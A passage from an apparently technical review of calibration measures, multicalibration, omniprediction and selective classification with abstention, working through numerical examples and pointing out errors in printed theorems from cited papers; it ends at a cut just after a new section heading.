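The same problem arises in measuring calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give an example with two equally likely inputs, a with label 0 and b with label 1. A forecaster that states 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead states 0.49 for a and 0.51 for b, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.49, because the true frequencies at those two values are 0 and 1.

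Binning the predictions does not solve this. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin (provided the bins are not too narrow) and the measured error is 0. With an even number, a bin edge at 0.5 separates them and the measured error is 0.49. The number of bins also matters in practice. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing it changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

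They propose measuring a forecaster f's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated forecasters g. In the example, a forecaster that always states 0.5 is calibrated and differs from f by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01.

Calibration distance is hard to compute. Every way of sorting inputs into groups gives one calibrated forecaster, and ten inputs have 115,975 groupings. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard even if the whole distribution is known. An efficient algorithm exists when all inputs are equally likely and the labels have no noise, but dropping either condition makes the problem hard again.

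The distance also depends on information that predictions and labels do not contain, so it can differ between two cases in which they have the same joint distribution. Suppose a forecaster states 0.4 for half of the inputs and 0.6 for the other half, and half of the labels in each group are 1. If every label is a coin flip, the only calibrated forecast is 0.5, at distance 0.1. Suppose instead that there are twelve equally likely inputs with fixed labels. Six get a forecast of 0.4, and three of these have label 1. A calibrated forecaster can keep 0.4 for the three 0s and two of the 1s, and by symmetry keep 0.6 for three 1s and two 0s. Only the remaining 1 and the remaining 0 must move to 0.5, so the distance is at most 0.1 × 2/12, or about 0.017.

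The smooth calibration error avoids the jumps and needs only predictions and labels. It is the largest value of

E[w(f(X)) (Y − f(X))]

over all weight functions w with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. Without the limit on slope, w could be −1 at 0.49 and 1 at 0.51, and the result would be the ordinary calibration error. With the limit, w can change by only 0.02 between these points, which gives 0.0049.

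| Forecast and labels | Calibration error | Distance from calibration | Smooth calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both inputs, labels 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 and 0.51, labels 0 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.0049 |
| 0.4 and 0.6, every label a coin flip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 and 0.6, twelve inputs with fixed labels | 0.1 | at most 0.017 | 0.01 |

Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth calibration error is within a factor of 2 of the smallest distance from calibration that the predictions and labels allow. The true distance can be larger, but is at most 4√(2s), where s is the smooth calibration error. This upper bound is weak. It is about 0.057 when s = 0.0001 and 0.57 when s = 0.01. No measure computed only from predictions and labels can avoid the square root. A simpler upper bound is the binned calibration error plus the width of the widest bin. For example, with ten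 equal-width bins and a true binned error of 0.02, the distance is at most 0.12.

Held-out data can certify the smooth calibration error of any forecaster, including one that uses temperature scaling. Qiao shows that estimating this error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples for any distribution, and that it can be computed with a linear program. The impossibility theorem therefore depends on the strict definition of calibration, which requires outcome frequencies to match the forecast at every exact forecast value.

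Seeing the inputs as well gives only limited help. Qiao studies the distance from calibration computed by treating the sample as the whole distribution. With about 1/ε³ examples, this sample distance is unlikely to exceed the true distance by more than ε, so a large value is good evidence of miscalibration. A small value is weaker evidence of calibration, because the sample distance can be far below the true one. Any method that estimates the true distance to within ε in both directions needs at least order √M/ε examples, where M is the number of possible inputs. One reason is that distinguishing coin-flip labels from labels fixed for each input requires seeing some inputs twice. With a million equally likely inputs, the first repeat takes on the order of a thousand draws. Qiao reports that Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues independently found a √M lower bound for a related distance, computed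 from predictions and labels alone.

A small distance from calibration does not determine how well Chow's rule will perform with a forecast, because shifting the forecast by 0.01 can move many inputs across the rule's threshold.

### Can training alone produce calibration?

A loss is proper if stating the true probability minimizes its expected value. Squared loss, (y − f(x))², is proper, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks. Since η minimizes every proper loss and is calibrated, many people expect training on a proper loss to give calibrated forecasts. The user guide for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn makes this claim about logistic regression.

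Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model. In their counterexample, half of the examples have label 0 and x uniform between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and x uniform between −1 and 3. The two labels are equally likely when x is between −1 and 1, and x determines the label outside that range. The logistic curve with the lowest cross-entropy rises steadily across the middle and predicts about 0.81 just below x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5. Logistic regression could be perfectly calibrated by always predicting 0.5, but its cross-entropy would be higher.

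The condition they give instead concerns what a simple adjustment could still gain. A gentle adjustment replaces each stated probability v with v + u(v), where the function u has slope at most 1 and the result stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in average squared loss that any gentle adjustment can achieve. For every forecaster and distribution,

s² ≤ gap ≤ 2s,

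where s is again the smooth calibration error. If no gentle adjustment can reduce the squared loss by more than 0.0001, s is at most 0.01.

The first inequality has a short proof. Take any weight function w allowed in the definition of s, and let b be the average of w(f(X))(Y − f(X)). Adding b·w(f(x)) to each prediction changes the average squared loss by −2b² plus b² times the average of w². Since w² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least b², and clipping predictions to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase it. So if any smooth calibration error remains, some gentle adjustment reduces the loss.

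Because the slope is limited, a forecaster can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible forecaster. In the example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, a steep adjustment to 0 and 1 would eliminate the squared loss, but an adjustment within the slope limit can only move the predictions to 0.48 and 0.52, which reduces the loss by 0.0097. For cross-entropy, the adjustment applies to the log-odds, and a gap of 0.0002 guarantees that s is at most 0.01.

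Logistic regression fails the condition because its curves cannot take the adjusted shape. A model class does better if it contains every gentle adjustment of its members. Suppose training minimizes squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and that an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. The learner could have chosen the adjusted model, so that model's squared loss can be at most λ lower than the trained model's, and s is at most √λ. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that deep networks behave somewhat like this, since a few extra layers can carry out the adjustment.

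For real networks, the theorem explains good calibration but does not prove it, because it concerns the loss on the whole distribution and assumes that training finds the minimum. When a network has memorized a small training set, it may be impossible to reduce its loss further on that set but possible to reduce it a lot on new inputs. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Certifying calibration still requires held-out examples, which a user can use to estimate s directly.

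### Multicalibration

A calibrated forecaster, such as one that always states the base rate, can be badly wrong about a recognizable group. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. Among the members of any group who receive probability v, a share v should have label 1. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018).

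Separate bins for every combination of groups would soon have too little data, since 20 overlapping groups can create about a million combinations. Multicalibration requires calibration only within each group, taken one at a time. Its approximate version weights the average gap in a group by the group's share of all inputs. With a tolerance of 0.01, the average gap can therefore be as large as 0.1 in a group that makes up a tenth of inputs, and the guarantee doesn't limit the gap at all in a group that makes up a hundredth.

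The basic algorithm repairs an existing forecaster.

1. Find a group and a stated probability for which the frequency of label 1 is clearly different from that probability.
2. Shift the forecasts for those inputs by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such case remains.

The repair procedure stops because every repair lowers the average squared loss. Shifting a share m of inputs by a gap Δ lowers it by mΔ². In multiaccuracy, a weaker version of multicalibration that checks only the average error within each group, every repair has mΔ above the tolerance ε. Since m is at most 1, mΔ² is above ε², so there can be at most 1/ε² repairs. Multicalibration takes more repairs because it also separates inputs by their stated probability, so each violation may involve only a few inputs.

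If the list of groups is short, the search in step 1 can check each one. For a rich class, such as all groups that a linear classifier can define, the search needs a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds a classifier with some advantage over guessing whenever the class contains a sufficiently good one. Weak agnostic learning is as hard as full agnostic learning, up to polynomial factors, so the computational obstacles from the section on noisy labels also apply here.

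### One forecaster for every abstention penalty

An omnipredictor is a single forecaster that a user can adapt to many losses after training. For each loss in a family, some simple function of its forecast does nearly as well as the best member of a given class for that loss. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for the standard isotonic regression algorithm, where the class consists of all monotone recalibrations of one score. Multicalibration gives omnipredictors for much richer classes.

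*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) adds the option to abstain. Its method first trains a forecaster h that is multicalibrated for a class C of concepts, which are functions that can define groups or make predictions. The user then chooses the losses for each kind of error and for abstaining. Following Chow's reasoning, the method treats h(x) as if it were η(x) and takes whichever option has the lowest expected loss.

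The theorem compares the result with every rival that takes a concept from C and turns its output into answers and abstentions by any rule at all. The method's average loss is higher than the rival's by at most

4εβ + εB,

where ε is the multicalibration error, β is a bound on the size of the losses, and B limits how fast the losses change with the prediction. The user's weights on false positives, false negatives and abstentions must add up to at most 1. The second term comes from rounding the concepts' outputs to multiples of ε, which yes/no concepts do not need.

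The proof divides the inputs into cells on which h states the same probability p and the rival's concept gives the same output, so each rule takes a single action throughout a cell. If the frequency of label 1 in a cell is p, the method's action has the lowest expected loss, and the rival's action can do no better. Each action's expected loss is linear in this frequency, so if the true frequency is φ instead, the difference between the two expected losses changes by at most 4β|φ−p|. Multicalibration keeps the average of |φ−p| over the cells to at most ε, which gives the first term.

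For the ordinary Chow loss and yes/no concepts, the same argument gives a simpler bound. The expected losses of answering 1, answering 0 and abstaining have slopes −1, 1 and 0 in p, so replacing p with φ changes the difference between any two of them by at most 2|φ−p|, and the excess loss is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01, a single forecaster's expected loss is within 0.02 of the best rival's for every abstention penalty d.

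How well a multicalibrated forecaster performs depends on the concepts. In the three-group example, suppose the only concept is membership in the η = 0.95 group. The forecaster that predicts 0.95 for this group and 0.62 for the rest is multicalibrated. At d = 0.35, its forecasts give a Chow loss of 0.20. No rival using this concept can do better, although Chow's rule with the true η has a loss of 0.185. If we add a concept that picks out the 0.7 group, the forecaster must separate the last two groups, and it then matches Chow's rule at every d. A forecaster that always predicts the base rate is not multicalibrated if the class contains the first concept.

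The usual definition of multicalibration only requires the forecaster's errors to be uncorrelated with each concept at each stated probability. This is too weak for concepts with more than two values. Suppose a concept equals 0 on half of the inputs, −1 on a quarter and 1 on a quarter, and the label is 1 exactly where the concept is 0. A forecaster that always states 0.5 has errors uncorrelated with this concept, but a rival that answers 1 where the concept is 0, and 0 elsewhere, never errs. *Omnipredictors* (2021) shows more generally that multicalibration for a class does not give an omnipredictor for thresholds of its concepts or for non-convex losses. Casacuberta and Kanade's proof avoids this problem only because it requires the stronger condition that the frequency be right in every cell. For yes/no concepts, the two conditions agree up to a constant factor.

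Adapting the forecaster to a new loss takes almost no computation. The method always abstains on a single interval of stated probabilities, which depends on the losses and not on the data. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of 0.3 when the label is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, the method abstains for stated probabilities of label 1 between 0.125 and 0.75. A hospital that starts to worry more about missed diagnoses can change the interval without retraining the forecaster.

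Casacuberta and Kanade tested the method on 10,000 synthetic examples, using small decision trees as the concepts. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, their forecaster had coverage of 53 per cent and a total loss of 0.139. A tree trained specifically for that loss had coverage of 4 per cent and a loss of 0.194. The comparison somewhat overstates the forecaster's advantage, because the tree barely improved on abstaining everywhere, which has a loss of 0.2.

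Training takes the most computation. Casacuberta and Kanade estimate that multicalibration takes order 1/ε⁶ calls to a weak agnostic learner, or, ignoring constants, about a million for ε = 0.1 and 10¹² for ε = 0.01. Without abstention, a forecaster that is calibrated overall and multiaccurate is enough for many families of losses, and training it takes only order 1/ε² calls. Whether such a forecaster is enough with abstention is an open question. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) adds that, even without abstention, researchers know little about how hard these two properties are to achieve compared with omniprediction itself.

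The less demanding combination is enough for one related goal. Casacuberta and Kanade use it to build a classifier that makes errors on at most a share ε of all inputs. They also limit its abstentions in each group in a chosen collection, compared with the best error-free pair of classifiers for that group, as in reliable agnostic learning. The extra abstentions in any group make up at most a share ε of all inputs. The bound on errors is much looser within a small group. With ε = 0.01, the classifier could be wrong on a fifth of a group that makes up 5 per cent of inputs.

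## How much does abstention suffer when the stated probabilities are wrong?

Chow's rule compares probabilities with fixed thresholds and is optimal only if the probabilities are the true ones. The methods in the last section reduce the errors in a forecast but never remove them all. A forecast can be wrong on average over the inputs that share a stated probability, wrong at particular inputs, or wrong about which inputs are safer. How much each error matters depends partly on whether the user takes the threshold from the stated probabilities or tunes it afterwards.

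### Calibration error

Let s(x) be the stated probability that the classifier's answer at x is right. With two labels, this is the larger of η̂(x) and 1−η̂(x). Suppose the classifier answers only when s(x) is at least 1−t, where t is the largest chance of error that the user will tolerate. If s is calibrated, the selective risk is at most t. If it isn't, the selective risk is the sum of two averages over the answered inputs:

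selective risk = average of (1 − s) + average of (s − share of right answers).

The first average is at most t, because every answered input has s(x) at least 1−t. The second is the classifier's overconfidence on the inputs it answers. Calibration error averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency over all inputs. In the worst case the whole of it comes from the answered ones, so

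selective risk ≤ t + (calibration error)/(coverage).

With t = 0.05, a calibration error of 0.02 and a coverage of 0.4, the bound is 0.05 + 0.02/0.4 = 0.10, twice t. A classifier reaches this bound if it states 0.95 for every input it answers but is right on only 90 per cent of them, while its stated probabilities on the 60 per cent of inputs it declines are exactly right. Its calibration error is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and its selective risk is 10 per cent.

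Errors in the stated probabilities matter more at low coverage because selective risk is measured only on the answered inputs. An average gap of 0.02 over all inputs could come from a gap of 0.05 on 40 per cent of them, or of 0.2 on 10 per cent. A more cautious threshold can therefore weaken the guarantee. If the user lowers t to 0.01 and coverage falls to 0.1, the bound rises to 0.21.

Only overconfidence raises the selective risk above t. If the average stated probability over all inputs equals the overall share of correct answers, overconfidence accounts for exactly half of the calibration error, and the bound in the example falls to 0.075. The user can also tighten the bound by replacing t with the average of 1−s over the answered inputs, which can be computed without labels.

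The previous section explained why nobody can measure the exact calibration error of a score that takes a different value at almost every input. The binned calibration error is enough to bound the selective risk if 1−t is the edge of a bin, because the answered inputs then make up whole bins and only the average gap in each bin affects the risk. A user with enough labelled examples can instead count the errors among the answered ones. The calibration bound is more useful to someone who has only a published calibration error and wants to know what it implies at different thresholds.

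A classifier with a small calibration error can still have zero coverage. If every answer is right with probability 0.95 and the stated probability is always 0.949, the calibration error is only 0.001, but with t = 0.05 the classifier abstains on every input. Under the Chow loss with a penalty d of 0.05, this doesn't increase the expected loss, which is the same for answering and abstaining, but a user who needs answers gets none.

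### Errors at individual inputs

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be too coarse to match Chow's rule, so calibration error does not determine how much Chow loss a wrong forecast adds. To find the added loss, we need the error at each input, |η(x) − η̂(x)|. This error matters only if it moves the estimate across one of the thresholds, d or 1−d (0.2 or 0.8 when d = 0.2).

| True η | Estimate η̂ | Best choice | Choice based on η̂ | Extra expected loss |
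|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | answer 1 | answer 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | answer 1 | abstain | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | abstain | answer 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | abstain | answer 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | answer 0 | answer 1 | 0.8 |

Estimating 0.95 as 0.85 does not change the loss, because both numbers are above 0.8. If the classifier estimates 0.7 as 0.85, however, it answers with an expected loss of 0.3 instead of abstaining with a loss of 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the expected loss on each such input. In the three-group example, 30 per cent of inputs have η = 0.7, so this mistake raises the Chow loss from 0.125 to 0.155.

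When one threshold lies between η and η̂, the extra loss at that input is the distance from η to that threshold. In the last row of the table, both thresholds lie between η and η̂, so the extra loss is the sum of the distances from η to each threshold, 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8.

Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use this to bound the total damage. Their Theorem 2 compares Chow's rule with η̂ in place of η to the rule with the true η. For every δ ≥ 0, the excess Chow loss is at most

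2(1−d) P(|η − η̂| > δ) + δ P_d(δ),

where P_d(δ) is the probability that η lies within δ of d, plus the probability that it lies within δ of 1−d. Since this holds for every δ, the best bound is the infimum over δ.

The proof treats large and small errors separately. Where η̂ is off by more than δ, the extra loss is at most 2(1−d), because η is never farther than 1−d from either threshold. This bound is loose, since the loss on any input is at most 1. Where η̂ is off by at most δ, it can fall on the wrong side of a threshold only if η is within δ of that threshold, and each such error adds at most δ to the loss.

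In the three-group example, suppose η̂ is 0.85 for the 0.7 group and correct elsewhere. The bound is smallest at δ = 0.15, where the first term is zero. The 0.7 and 0.95 groups both have η within 0.15 of the threshold 0.8, and together they make up 80 per cent of inputs, so the bound is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The actual excess is 0.03. The bound is loose because it includes the 0.95 group, whose estimate is correct, and because it uses a loss of 0.15 for the 0.7 group, where the actual loss is 0.1.

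The second term is small when few inputs have η near a threshold. Herbei and Wegkamp express this as a margin condition, which requires that, for some constants A and α ≥ 0, the probability that η lies within δ of a given threshold is at most Aδ^α. If the estimate is within δ of η everywhere, the excess Chow loss is then at most 2Aδ^(1+α). Setting α = 0 assumes nothing. If the values of η spread smoothly across the thresholds, α is 1, and halving the estimate's error divides the bound by four. In the three-group example, no input has η closer than 0.1 to a threshold, so an estimate that differs from η by less than 0.1 everywhere has no excess Chow loss.

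In the earlier example with ten numerical features, halving the bound on the excess Chow loss takes about 4,000 times as many examples without the margin condition, and 64 times as many under the condition with α = 1.

A user cannot check any of this on a trained model without further assumptions, because nobody observes η. Held-out labels give the Chow loss of the user's rule but not the loss of the best rule. The best rule's loss is d if every label is a coin flip and 0 if each input has a fixed label, and a sample may not distinguish these two cases, as the last section explained.

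### A separate threshold for each label

One can change the thresholds instead of correcting the probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) argue in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They propose a separate threshold for each label. The classifier answers with the most probable label only if its estimated probability exceeds that label's threshold.

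Suppose that on half of the inputs a classifier predicts label 1 with a stated confidence of 0.85 and is right 70 per cent of the time. On the other half it predicts label 0 with a stated confidence of 0.75 and is right 90 per cent of the time. With d = 0.2, abstaining everywhere and answering everywhere both have a Chow loss of 0.2. A single threshold between 0.75 and 0.85 raises the loss to 0.25, because the classifier then answers only on the half where it is less accurate. With thresholds of 0.9 for label 1 and 0.7 for label 0, it answers only on the more accurate half, and the loss falls to 0.15.

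The best set of separate thresholds is never worse than the best single threshold, because the user can always make them equal. But the user has to choose them from data, and 100 candidates for each of two labels give 10,000 pairs. If 500 answers contain no errors, the union bound from the section on held-out examples then certifies a selective risk of at most 2.4 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for 100 single thresholds. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels.

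Fumera and colleagues report that their rule did better than Chow's on land images that combine data from several remote sensors. The rule helps only if the errors in the probabilities differ from label to label, as they do in the example. It doesn't help when a classifier is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others with the same predicted label. If all the stated probabilities are too high but still rank the inputs correctly, a single higher threshold is enough to restore the best trade-off.

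### When only the order matters

A user who tunes the threshold on held-out data can ignore the score's numerical values and needs the score only to rank inputs by their chance of error. Franc and colleagues call a score that does this a proper uncertainty score. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier errs at x. A score u is proper if u(x) < u(x′) whenever r(x) < r(x′). Thresholding u at a suitable point then selects the same inputs as thresholding r, so a proper score is enough for all three abstention problems in the first section. The definition applies to any fixed classifier, including a poor one, because r is that classifier's own chance of error.

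The risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each coverage as the threshold moves. At a given coverage, let m be the share of all inputs that a proper score would answer but the actual score skips. The classifier answers an equal share of worse inputs in their place. Each replacement raises the chance of error by at most 1, so the selective risk is at most

m/(coverage)

above the lowest possible for that classifier and coverage. Consider again the score that ranks the 0.7 group first and the 0.95 group second. At a coverage of 0.5, m is 0.3 and the bound is 0.6. The actual increase is 0.15, from 5 to 20 per cent, because each replacement raises the chance of error by only 0.25.

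A strictly increasing change to the score does not change the curve at all, and Rabanser concludes that monotone recalibration cannot remove ranking error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), a later version of the same work, makes the weaker claim that monotone recalibration has a limited effect. The weaker claim is correct, for two reasons.

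First, some monotone methods have flat steps. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores when their observed frequencies are in the wrong order. For the badly ordered score above, it gives the 0.7 and 0.95 groups the same stated probability, 0.856. If the classifier chooses at random among these tied inputs, its selective risk at a coverage of 0.5 falls from 20 to 14.4 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the correct order. Merging can also do harm, because histogram binning gives many inputs the same score even when their original order was right, and the classifier then has to choose among them at random. Rabanser and Papernot wrongly say at one point that isotonic regression and histogram binning leave the set of answered inputs unchanged, but they later correctly advise against binning because it destroys the order within each bin.

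Second, when there are more than two labels, temperature scaling divides each label's raw output by the temperature T, and this can reorder inputs. In a three-label example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw outputs −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the classifier answers the first input before the second. At T = 3 the probabilities are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. The higher temperature shifts probability from the top label to the others, and the first input's top label loses more because two labels are moderately behind it.

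Two inputs change places whenever the temperature at which they tie lies between T = 1 and the temperature the user ends up with, which doesn't require a precise choice of temperature. Their argument that such reversals are vanishingly rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures therefore fails. Experiments are needed to determine how many pairs change places and whether the new order is better.

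### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an oracle that gives the same answers but starts with the correct ones. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is a, the oracle's accuracy is 1 at any coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond that. The selective-classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy at the same coverage. The gap area is the average of this gap over all coverages from 0 to 1.

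Their Theorem 1 is meant to split the gap into its causes, but it is false as printed. It claims that the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

- noise, the average of 1 − max(η, 1−η) over the answered inputs;
- approximation error, the average of |η_h − η| over the answered inputs, where η_h is the probability that the classifier's answer is right;
- ranking error, the difference between the accuracy with the best order at that coverage and the actual accuracy.

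Suppose η is 0.4 at every input, the classifier always answers 1, and coverage is 0.4. The classifier is right 40 per cent of the time, so the oracle's accuracy is 1 and the gap is 0.6. The noise term is 0.4. The approximation term is zero because η_h equals η whenever the answer is 1, and the ranking term is zero because all inputs are equally risky. The three terms add up to 0.4, which is less than the gap.

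The longer proof in the appendix does not fix this. It assumes that a classifier with accuracy a must be certain to be right on at least a fraction a of inputs, but the classifier in the example is never certain to be right. The approximation term can also be far too large. It is 1 when η is 0 and the classifier correctly answers 0.

Two changes give a correct statement. The approximation term should be the average of max(η, 1−η) − η_h, the error that the best answer would avoid. And both this term and the noise term should be averages over the inputs that the best order would answer at that coverage. Then

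selective risk = noise + avoidable error + ranking error.

The gap never exceeds the selective risk, and the two are equal when coverage is at most a. In the counterexample, the sum is now 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. For the badly ordered score at a coverage of 0.3, the sum is 0.05 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.30. Averaging the noise over the answered inputs, as in the printed theorem, would give 0.30 for noise alone, so adding the ranking error would count the same loss twice.

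Rabanser and Papernot conclude from their theorem that practitioners should find out whether noisy labels, a weak classifier or a bad order causes most of the errors. The corrected version still supports this advice, but the terms depend on η, so experiments can only estimate them indirectly.

### What experiments show about recalibration and order

Rabanser and Papernot trained a small convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50, on collections of photographs, and averaged the results over five runs. They compared several confidence scores, including the highest stated probability, that probability after temperature scaling, and the average prediction of five separately trained networks. Rabanser gives these figures for StanfordCars, which has 196 types of car.

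| Score | Small network: gap area | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap area | ResNet-18: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stated probability | 0.176 | 0.110 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.177 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Average of five networks | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Temperature scaling removed more than three quarters of the small network's calibration error but barely changed the gap area, so any reordering it caused had little net effect. Temperature scaling still helps a user who sets the threshold from the stated probabilities. At a coverage of 0.4, it lowers the calibration term in the bound on selective risk from 0.275 to 0.063.

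Averaging five networks reduced the gap area by about a tenth for the small network and a quarter for ResNet-18. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the reduction to the new order, which is probably part of the explanation, but averaging also changes the answers, and the gap area depends on how many are right. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 made far more difference than any change of score.

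The gap area depends on accuracy. If a classifier with accuracy a answers inputs in random order, its accuracy is a at every coverage, and its gap area is −a ln a. We can apply this formula to another of their experiments, in which two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area with random order |
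|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 0.562 | 0.114 | 0.324 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 0.689 | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 0.596 | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 0.745 | 0.082 | 0.219 |

Rabanser and Papernot observe that the larger model has the smaller gap area on both tests. But in all four cases the gap area is between 35 and 37 per cent of what a random order would give. The larger model answers more questions correctly, but by this measure it is no better than the smaller one at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

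To study noise, they tested the 4-billion-parameter model on the easiest and noisiest quarters of the MMLU questions. The gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random order cannot have a gap area above 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the noisiest quarter. They attribute the difference to noise in the questions. However, they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, which also picks out questions that have a clear answer but are hard for a model, so the comparison cannot separate noise from avoidable error.

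### Learning a better order

Franc and colleagues offer two ways to learn an uncertainty score for an already trained classifier. The simpler one is regression, in which a second model learns to predict the classifier's loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) by minimizing squared error. The best possible prediction is r(x), which is a proper score.

The other method targets the order directly. For each wrong answer, it counts the examples that the score ranks as equally or more uncertain, then adds up these counts. A wrong answer given with high confidence therefore adds more than one given with low confidence. If no two scores tie, the total divided by the square of the number of examples is within a factor of 2 of the area under the risk–coverage curve. A smooth version of the count is convex in the scores, so a computer can minimize it.

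Both methods are consistent: with unlimited data and no restriction on the score, the minimizer ranks inputs correctly. Like the consistency of surrogate losses, this does not guarantee finding the best score in a limited class. In experiments by Franc and colleagues, the second method consistently beat common baselines and matched the best methods designed for particular kinds of models.

Rabanser and Papernot use the regression idea as a test for bad order. They train a second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. Its advantage V is the amount by which its squared error falls below that of the first network's own stated chance of error. For the best possible predictor, V equals the average squared difference between the stated and the true chance of error, and the ranking error at coverage c is then at most

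√(2V/c).

This is because the classifier answers the inputs with the lowest stated chance of error. It can prefer a worse input to a better one only if the stated chance is wrong for at least one of them, and misplaced inputs make up at most a fraction 2c of all inputs. With V = 0.001, the ranking error is at most 0.07 at a coverage of 0.4 and 0.14 at a coverage of 0.1.

Rabanser and Papernot print this bound without the division by c, and that version fails at low coverage. Suppose a network assigns probability 1 to its answer on 1 per cent of inputs and is always wrong there. On all other inputs, it correctly gives a 10 per cent chance of error. V is 0.01, so the printed bound is 0.14. But at a coverage of 0.01 the network answers only the inputs it gets wrong, and the ranking error is 0.9.

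In their experiments with ResNet-18, the second network had almost no advantage on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and on StanfordCars, it clearly outperformed the ordinary and temperature-scaled scores but improved little on the average of five networks.

They conclude that a classifier is effectively optimal when the second network can't beat the classifier's own estimates, and that a large advantage for the second network proves that the classifier ranks inputs badly. Neither conclusion holds in general. A second network may fail because it is too small or has too little data, and even a perfect ranking doesn't remove the noise or the avoidable errors. If a classifier overstates every chance of error by 0.1 but ranks the inputs correctly, a second network can still gain an advantage of 0.01.

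## What happens when the model behind the uncertainty estimate is wrong?

Some learners estimate uncertainty from a model instead of a score. They find the classifiers or distributions that still fit the data, and treat disagreement among them as a reason to abstain. If the model class excludes the true classifier or distribution, all the candidates that fit can give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement triggers an abstention.

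### When the whole version space is wrong

The consistent selective strategy answers only where every classifier in the version space gives the same label, and it never errs if the class contains the true classifier. Suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and a learner assumes a threshold determines the label, but the label is actually 1 only between 0.5 and 0.9.

With 20 training examples, the chance that none falls above 0.9 is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. In that case, the training labels match a threshold at 0.5. Every consistent threshold lies in a gap around 0.5, so they all assign label 1 to inputs above 0.9, and the strategy mislabels all of those inputs. It abstains on about 9 per cent of inputs, all near 0.5, and its selective risk is about 11 per cent instead of zero.

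If an example falls above 0.9, it has label 0, and no threshold fits both it and any example labelled 1. The version space is then empty, which proves the assumption false. The only exception is a sample with no examples between 0.5 and 0.9, which happens about once in 27,000 samples.

More data makes the undetected failure less likely, and with 50 examples its chance is 0.5 per cent. More generally, the standard bound on the error rate of a consistent classifier holds with high probability whether or not the class contains the truth. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.1 per cent. When the strategy answers wrongly, every classifier in the version space is wrong, so if some classifier fits the data, the strategy answers wrongly on at most this share of all inputs. Without the realizable assumption, the guarantee therefore holds only on average over inputs, and the strategy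 may always be wrong in some rare region.

A guarantee can avoid assumptions about the class if it starts from measured error rates. In *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, Balsubramani (2016) takes a fixed collection of classifiers, an upper bound on the error rate of each, and a large set of unlabelled inputs. The method finds the abstaining rule with the lowest Chow loss under the worst labelling consistent with those bounds. This rule takes a weighted vote of the classifiers, always answers when the vote is decisive, and abstains more often the closer the vote is.

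Suppose two classifiers each err on at most 10 per cent of inputs and disagree on 10 per cent. Exactly one of them is wrong on every disputed input, so these inputs account for 10 of the 20 percentage points of error that the two bounds allow in total. An error on an undisputed input counts against both classifiers, so at most 5 per cent of inputs can be undisputed and wrong. Answering only where the two agree therefore gives coverage 0.9 and a selective risk of at most 5.6 per cent. In the threshold example, even the best threshold gets everything above 0.9 wrong, so no valid error bound is below 10 per cent and this method could not have guaranteed zero error.

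### Why a posterior becomes certain of a wrong model

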